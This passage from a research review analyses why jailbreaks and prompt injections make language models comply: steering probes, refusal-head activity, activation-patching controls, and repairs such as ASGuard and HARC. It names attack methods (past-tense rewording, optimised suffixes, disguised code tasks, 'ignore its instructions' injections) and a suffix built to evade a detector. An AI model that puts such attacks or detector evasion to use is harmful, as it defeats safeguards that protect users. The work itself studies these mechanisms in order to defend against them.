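| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Ministral 8B | 45 | 25 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Average | 21.0 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 11.8 |

On average, steering with the neural-network probe reduced harmful answers much more than steering with the linear one. More than half of the improvement came from Ministral, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen hardly changed. Steering in the opposite direction raised compliance, and the neural-network probe again had the larger effect.

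Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear. But the two methods also differ in strength, because the linear method always subtracts the same amount, while the other adapts the amount to each prompt. The result also depends on the setup. When the researchers trained and applied the probes at a single middle layer, the linear probe reduced harmful answers more than the neural network did, to 13.2% compared with 16.2%, although they didn't limit the loss in MMLU score in that test.

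The experiment shows that these features affect whether a model complies. It can't show that jailbreaks work by changing them, or whether different attacks need different corrections, because none of the test requests contained a jailbreak. Researchers could test this by training a probe on nine attack methods and using it to steer the model during successful attacks of a tenth type.

### Different patterns as the reply begins

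A third study, *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), compared how jailbreaks affect the attention heads that promote refusal or agreement. It tested seven attacks on five models, all of them either Llama models or Vicuna models based on Llama. That is far fewer attacks than in the other two studies, but they come from five families, including attacks that other language models write and refine. The study is a later version of *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint by the same seven authors that also tested seven attacks on five models, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

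The researchers scored each head by how much its output directly favoured a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusals and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active these two heads were. A value of 1 is the average on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and the average on harmless requests for the agreement head.

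| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (a reworded request inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (a code-completion task) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (prompts bred by a genetic algorithm) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
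| GCG (an optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (prompts refined by other models) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head, but the figures for Llama 2 7B don't support that. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at almost full strength, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN barely strengthened the agreement head. Even the last step before the reply therefore seems to differ between attacks in this model, at least as measured by these two heads.

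The change that makes a jailbreak succeed can also come after the reply has begun. In one AutoDAN example, the model started to refuse and the refusal head was active, but the head's activity then faded and the model helped with the request.

The researchers also trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The heads had shifted further from refusal towards agreement on jailbreak prompts that the probes rated as more harmless, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. The preprint says that its circuit analysis "uncovers the causes of these deceptions", but the published version warns against interpreting its probe results as causal. Neither version reports an experiment that restores a head's activity during a jailbreak to see whether the refusal returns.

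The way He and colleagues scored the heads also limits what the study can show about how a jailbreak starts. The score counts only a head's direct effect on the next word, so it favours heads in late layers. A head in layer 5 that weakens refusal by affecting layer 20 could score near zero.

The same attacks can also have different effects on different models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared the harmful openings of attacked replies with the openings each model was likely to use without the attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the harmful openings were unlikely without the attack. In Qwen 3.8, 57% were already likely but became harmful only in the context of the attack. The study describes these as observable patterns, not causes.

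### A shared last step with different causes

The findings on vectors and probes may not conflict. Attacks could all end by weakening the refusal signal but do so in different ways. We can show this by adding two numbers to the toy model. Let *g* be the strength of the link between harmfulness and refusal, and let *p* be a push towards answering. The refusal signal is then

$$b = g \times a - p$$

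As before, the model refuses when *b* is above 1. Each of the three jailbreaks below changes one number and reduces *b* from 2 to 0. The last four columns show what the model does if we restore a single number to its value in the plain request.

| Prompt | (*a*, *g*, *p*, *b*) | Restore *a* | Restore *g* | Restore *p* | Restore *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2, 1, 0, 2) | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
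| Jailbreak that hides the harm | (0, 1, 0, 0) | refuses | answers | answers | refuses |
| Jailbreak that breaks the link | (2, 0, 0, 0) | answers | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Jailbreak that pushes for an answer | (2, 1, 2, 0) | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |

Every attack ends with the loss of *b*, and restoring *b* stops them all. But the loss has a different cause in each attack, and we can't identify that cause by restoring *b*.

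These jailbreaks would also produce results like those of Ball and colleagues. Subtracting the plain request from each jailbreak gives the vectors (−2, 0, 0, −2), (0, −1, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 2, −2). Their cosines are between 0.50 and 0.63, similar to the averages in the real models, but only because all three jailbreaks lower *b* by 2. If we subtract any of these vectors from any of the jailbreaks after the model has computed *b*, *b* returns to 2 and the model refuses.

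The harmfulness test can mislead here too. A harmless request has the state (0, 1, 0, 0), so subtracting it from the harmful request gives (2, 0, 0, 2), which again mixes harmfulness with refusal. Removing this direction from the third jailbreak's vector leaves (1, 0, 2, −1). Subtracting this remainder raises *b* only to 1, so the model still answers. A researcher might conclude that this jailbreak worked by hiding the harm, although it never changed *a*.

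The same model can produce results like those of Kirch and colleagues. Suppose we train a linear probe to separate the first jailbreak, which succeeds, from the plain request, which fails. This jailbreak lowers both *a* and *b* from 2 to 0, so the probe gives them equal weight and predicts success when *a + b* is below 2. For the other two jailbreaks, *a + b* is exactly 2, so the probe can't classify either. The probe therefore fails to transfer to new attacks, even though the vectors do transfer and *b* alone would have predicted every outcome.

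Real attacks also seem to differ before the last step. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal, while many suffix attacks leave it high. In Llama 2 7B, He and colleagues' probes classified DeepInception prompts as harmless in every layer, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers.

The refusal direction may not fully explain the last step either. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that how well an optimised suffix transfers is related both to how far it pushes activations away from the refusal direction and to how far it moves them perpendicular to it.

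### An experiment that could separate them

To test whether different jailbreaks share a cause or only a last step, researchers could take successful jailbreaks of several types and pair each one with the plain version of the same request, which the model refused. They would then restore one signal at a time, as in the toy table, and judge the whole answer.

Restoring the refusal signal just before the reply would test whether different jailbreaks share a last step. Testing whether they share a cause requires intervening earlier, for example by restoring the harmfulness signal at the tokens of the request and letting the later layers recompute everything else. If this brought back refusals for every type of jailbreak, it would support a shared cause. If each early intervention worked on only one type, while restoring the refusal signal worked on all types, the jailbreaks would share only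 the last step.

Another run could restore the early signal but hold the refusal signal at its jailbreak value. If the model answered again, the early signal would be acting through the refusal signal, but if it still refused, the early signal would have to be causing refusal by another route.

Ball and colleagues' comparison of layers comes closest to this experiment. In Qwen, they found that jailbreak vectors from early layers stopped far fewer attacks than those from middle layers. We would expect this if attacks start differently and converge later, but steering is often less effective in early layers anyway. They also used each layer's whole jailbreak vector, so they couldn't tell which part of it mattered.

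## When can a causal explanation be trusted, and does a successful repair confirm it?

Researchers test a detector on harmless prompts in the same wrappers as the attacks, because it may respond to the wrapper instead of the harm. Causal explanations need a similar test. If changing some activations restores a refusal, researchers also need to try changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right. If those changes restore the refusal too, the experiment doesn't support the explanation.

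### How an intervention can mislead

A large enough change to a model's activations can stop a harmful answer just by disrupting the model, so researchers need to compare a repair with a random change of the same size at the same layer and token. They should also check that the model refuses the request rather than producing gibberish.

Even a moderate change can put the model in a state that no prompt produces. Suppose a model refuses weapons requests in the state (0, 2) and fraud requests in the state (2, 0). The average of these states is (1, 1), which may not occur for any request, so researchers may learn little about real refusals from the model's response to it. Frank's suppression of the political direction, which reversed the signal, carried a similar risk. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the patch with activations from a single real run instead of an average.

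Patching along one direction can also activate a pathway that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units. In the version below, the first unit has no connection to the output, the second is 0 for every input, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
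| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5, but this doesn't show that it acts where the network stores its input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, and the patch doesn't touch it. The patch reads the difference between the two runs from the first unit and writes half of it into the second, which is normally silent.

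The same paper suggests removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would be evidence against a dormant route.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that researchers disagree about whether a dormant route explains one published result. They propose comparing any patch along chosen directions with a patch of the whole activation vector, which involves no choice of direction. In one example, they measured how far a small Qwen model's judgment of a film review moved from "great" towards "terrible". Patching along a single direction, trained to make "terrible" as likely as possible, moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole vector.

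Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of one part of a vector and of the remainder add up to the effect of the whole vector. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the part has an effect of 3, the remainder must have an effect of about −2. The direction looks powerful because it leaves out the remainder, which pushes the answer the other way. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared. Jailbreak researchers face the same problem when they use methods such as LOCA, which select patches by how strongly the patches restore refusal.

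One component can hide another's causal role by compensating when it is turned off. Suppose attention head A adds 2 to the refusal signal, and head B adds nothing while A is on but adds 2 when A is off. Turning off either head alone leaves the signal at 2, so neither seems to matter. If researchers turn off A while holding B at its usual output of 0, the signal falls to 0, which reveals A's role. A jailbreak that turned off only A would fail in this model, so a full explanation of a successful jailbreak has to include B.

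Several different changes may also work equally well, in which case none of them is *the* explanation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the likely location of truthfulness. Adding a truthfulness direction at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, but doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

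When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective on their own. The random heads had failed at first because the edit was poor, so a random control is fair only if researchers put the same effort into both edits.

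This result is less damaging for activation patching, because copying activations from a refused run can't teach a model something new, as a trained edit can. But it's still true, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues, that a successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one.

Finally, researchers can find the right feature and give it the wrong name, as happened with Chen and Lindsey's supposed bomb-making feature. They need to test the name separately, on text chosen to distinguish it from other possible names. A "harmful request" feature, for instance, should activate on harmful requests without alarming words but not on harmless requests with them.

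### A worked case: prompt injection

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* uses more of these controls than most studies. The researchers gave models the role of a customer service agent for a made-up company and sent them 300 queries, some of which told the model to ignore its instructions. In runs where the model complied, they replaced its activations at the last prompt token with the average from runs where it resisted, then counted how often this made the model resist.

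In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the patch had little effect up to layer 18 but worked about 90% of the time at layer 24. A probe could already detect the attack at the first layer, so the information was present many layers before this patch could change the model's behaviour.

For the most careful control, the researchers sampled several replies to each prompt and used the prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed. This rules out wording as the reason the replies to a given prompt differed.

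| Activations inserted at layer 24 | Chance of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Average from resisting runs | 93% |
| From a resisting run with matched content | 87% |
| Average from complying runs | 54% |
| Random change of the same size | 15% |

The random change made the model resist less, so disruption can't explain the increase to 93%. Inserting the average from complying runs had almost no effect, so the choice of average matters. The matched content gave nearly the same result as the overall average, so a difference in topic doesn't explain the increase either.

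The researchers also patched only the eight directions along which the activations varied most. This worked 81% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the whole vector, so there is no sign of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. But an excess can be missed by counting successes, because a reply that changes far more than necessary still counts as one success. In a slightly different test, patching the eight directions worked 85.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for eight random directions.

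Results in other settings show why each setting needs its own random control. The table gives the percentage of complying runs in which the model resisted after the patch.

| Setting | Resisting activations | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA attacks, layer 24 | 69.6 | 13.0 |
| BIPIA attacks, final layer | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Gandalf attacks, layer 24 | 65.9 | 31.8 |
| Gandalf attacks, final layer | 56.8 | 56.8 |
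| Two more varied public collections, layer 24 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text, final layer | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Agent reading a poisoned tool output, layer 16 | 28 | 31 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, layer 21 | 6 | 4 |

The random change matched the 60.9% at the final layer, so that result isn't strong evidence. The effect at layer 24 survived the control on all the public collections, though it was small on the varied ones. It didn't survive for agents, which act over many steps, and it was barely above chance in the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

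The researchers blame the poor result for the hidden instructions on the average, which they computed over 300 different topics. When they used activations from the simpler customer-service attacks instead, the patch worked on 95.5% of 44 cases at layer 24. This makes their explanation plausible, but the cases came from a different set of prompts, and the researchers compared the result with that set's own average, not with random noise.

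These controls support the claim that the activations at layer 24 affect whether the model complies, but they don't show that the decision originates there. When the researchers replaced only the output of layer 24's attention or only that of its MLP, the patch worked just 21.4% of the time in each case, so most of the signal must have come from earlier layers. They call layer 24 a "leverage point" rather than the place where the model first computes the decision, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

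The researchers also patched only one token, the last. In early layers, that token may not yet have gathered what it needs from the rest of the prompt, and later layers can still bring in the attack from other tokens after the patch. The experiment would therefore miss an early decision made at other tokens. LOCA, which patches several tokens, restored refusals at the start of Llama's responses when applied at layer 7, but it was tested on jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

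The paper offers further evidence by testing a prediction: if layer 24 carries the decision to comply, it should also be the best layer for detecting attacks. A detector there had an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at the first layer and 0.892 at the last. This prediction could have failed, but the comparison covers only three layers, and a detector can work well using activations that don't cause the model to comply.

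An attack on the detector also counts against this interpretation. The researchers optimised a suffix to lower the detector's score while still getting the model to comply, and the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 100% to 48%. The model can evidently comply when the detector's score is below the threshold, so the detector probably doesn't measure the decision itself.

### What a successful repair can show

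Developers sometimes go further than a temporary patch and change the model so that the diagnosed fault no longer occurs. If the attack then stops working, they may conclude that the diagnosis was correct. Whether the result confirms the diagnosis depends on what else the repair changed.

In the toy model, *b = g × a − p*, and the model refuses when *b* is above 1. An engineer thinks a jailbreak works by breaking *g*, the link between harmfulness and refusal. One possible repair keeps *g* at 1. Another, which doesn't depend on the diagnosis, adds 2 to *b* for every prompt.

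| Prompt | No repair | Keep *g* at 1 | Add 2 to *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that breaks the link | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Jailbreak that hides the harm | answers | answers | refuses |
| Jailbreak that pushes for an answer | answers | answers | refuses |
| Harmless request | answers | answers | refuses |

Keeping *g* at 1 stops only the jailbreak the engineer diagnosed, which is good evidence that the diagnosis is right. Adding 2 to *b* also stops that jailbreak, but would have done so whatever the cause.

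A repair that stops many attacks may still be specific, since several attacks might share the diagnosed cause. But the diagnosis then has to predict which attacks the repair will stop and which it won't, and the repaired model should still answer harmless requests. If a repair fails, the diagnosis may still be right and the repair too weak.

### ASGuard and the past-tense jailbreak

Some models refuse to explain how to make Molotov cocktails but answer when asked how people made them in the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads behind this jailbreak and built a repair that targets them.

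They rewrote the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench in the past tense. Using gradients, as LOCA does, they traced which components affected the answers, both for requests that the model answered only in the past tense and for requests that it refused in both tenses. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11 attention heads appeared only in the traces of successful attacks. Turning them off reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%. Across four models, the reduction was 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads.

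To repair the model, the researchers first train a multiplier for each number in the chosen heads' outputs, so that the model refuses the past-tense requests. With these multipliers in place, they fine-tune the whole model to refuse, and then remove the multipliers. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without depending on the vulnerable heads.

The table shows the results for Llama, with over-refusal measured on harmless prompts that look harmful. Each percentage in the fine-tuning rows is the share of refusals in the training data.

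| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 28.9% |
| Multipliers on random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% |
| Multipliers on the chosen heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| Full ASGuard, chosen heads | 8% | 66.8% |
| Full ASGuard, random heads | 5% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% |

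The comparison with random heads is the best support for the diagnosis. The full procedure stopped the attack with either set, but the model refused 22 percentage points fewer harmless prompts with the chosen heads. The choice of heads therefore seems to affect the repair's precision. However, as in Wang and Veitch's experiment, the random heads looked irrelevant with a simple edit but were effective with a trained one.

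The case against is that most of the drop in the attack's success comes with a rise in over-refusal. Linear interpolation between the two ordinary fine-tuned models suggests that a model with ASGuard's over-refusal rate would answer about 11% of the attacks. ASGuard answers 8%, which is only slightly better, and Park and colleagues built both the training and the test prompts from the same 100 requests. The other three models also refused more harmless prompts. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 12.9% to 70.5%, while the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 8%.

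The repair also made attacks unrelated to tense less effective. On the Llama model repaired for the past-tense jailbreak, the success rate fell from 15% to 1% for optimised suffixes and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. Park and colleagues rightly present this as a strength of the repair as a defence.

A repair's success is weak evidence about which heads caused an attack if a repair aimed at different heads works about as well. The researchers traced the suffix attack and LogiBreak separately and built a repair for each. The suffix attack's heads shared one head with the past-tense set, and LogiBreak's shared none. Yet the tailored repairs did no better than the past-tense repair on suffixes (1%) and only slightly better on LogiBreak (13%).

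The name "tense heads" is doubtful too. Park and colleagues trained a probe on each head to tell past from present tense, a task where guessing is right half the time. The best probe was right 77% of the time, and some did no better than guessing. Changing only the heads most sensitive to tense was also less effective than changing the whole set. Some of these heads may therefore contribute to the jailbreak by doing something other than detecting tense.

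### HARC and the link between harmfulness and refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, starts from the finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and measures both in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak. Persona prompts kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a code-completion task, lost both. PAIR prompts, which another model writes and refines, lost the harmfulness signal but kept the refusal signal. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress refusal before the model starts to reply.

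The repair fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that harmful prompts produce both signals. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines of the activations with the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

On harmless prompts, a similar loss pushes both cosines to zero or below. The researchers also apply these losses to the model's answer, train the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and penalise changes to its harmless answers.

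The researchers call this coupling, but the formula doesn't link the two signals. With cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the refusal term, so the model can reduce it just by strengthening refusal. A model could therefore achieve a low loss without learning to refuse *because* it has recognised harm.

The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with RepBend, an earlier method that pushes the activations for unsafe prompts away from their original values. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer, here from 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

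| Model | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 10.9% |
| Llama, refusal training | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 23.9% |
| Llama, RepBend | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 87.8% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 9.1% |
| Qwen, refusal training | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 33.9% |
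| Qwen, RepBend | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 100.0% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 2.6% |

With RepBend, Qwen refused every harmless prompt in the test, so the repair would work whatever caused the jailbreaks. HARC made three of the attacks much less harmful while the models refused *fewer* harmless XSTest prompts than before, so a general increase in refusal can't explain the improvement.

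The side effects were larger on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, where the refusal rate of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. An attacker who can change the model's weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples, roughly as many as it takes to undo ordinary refusal training.

To find out what the two signals contributed, the researchers trained versions that left out only the signal losses. With the losses included, average harmfulness over three attacks was 12.0 instead of 23.3 for Llama, and 17.3 instead of 40.0 for Qwen. The signal losses therefore add something to refusal training. But the researchers didn't test random directions or the refusal direction alone, so we can't tell whether the improvement depends on harmfulness and refusal in particular, or on training them together.

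CodeAttack, the attack that HARC repaired least, could support the diagnosis. If HARC works by strengthening the model's reaction to signs of harm, it should do little against an attack that leaves almost none. The researchers offer this explanation after seeing the result, and one of their reasons for it is wrong. They argue that the loss can't strengthen a signal that is absent, because its gradient is small when the activations are at right angles to the direction. For a cosine, the gradient has length

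$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest at right angles. The training set also contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to refuse prompts that resemble the plain requests it was trained on, and CodeAttack prompts don't.

Another of the study's experiments allows a sharper test. In CodeAttack, the harmfulness signal is missing from the prompt but partly returns in the answer. Training on the signals in the answer should therefore help more against this attack than training on those in the prompt. It did in Llama, where the harmfulness score was 22 for the answer and 27 for the prompt (lower is better). In Qwen, training on the prompt helped more, with a score of 27 compared with 33 for the answer. In both models, the full method, which combines the two kinds of training,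 did worse than either one alone.

### What would confirm a diagnosis

A convincing test of an explanation starts with a prediction about an attack that researchers didn't use to build it. Chen and Lindsey did something similar on a small scale when they used their trace to predict that Haiku would refuse a harmless version of the disguised question. Researchers can use a repair to run the same kind of test on whole families of attacks.

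For HARC, researchers could collect new types of jailbreak and measure both signals in the original model before testing the repaired one. If the diagnosis is right, the repair will stop attacks that keep at least one signal and mostly fail against those that lose both. The study reports results for persuasion and DeepInception but not their signals, so the test could begin with existing data.

For the past-tense jailbreak, the prediction should distinguish the effect of tense from other possible causes. Park and colleagues suggest that the past tense makes a request look like a historical question. To test this, researchers could write requests about past events in the present tense, such as a museum guide describing a riot as if it were happening now. Turning the heads off should stop some of these attacks if the heads respond to history, but should make little difference if they respond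 to grammar. Neither account predicts an effect on optimised suffixes.

The comparison should also test other explanations for the repair's success. Researchers should give the same training to random heads or directions, adjust each version until it refuses the same share of harmless prompts, and include harmless prompts in the same wrappers as the attacks. They should judge complete answers. Suppose the repair stopped the attacks researchers had predicted from the diagnosis, left the others working, and beat the random version at equal over-refusal. That result would be hard to explain unless the diagnosis was at least partly right. If the random version stopped the same attacks, the repair might still be worth using, but its success would not be evidence for the diagnosis.
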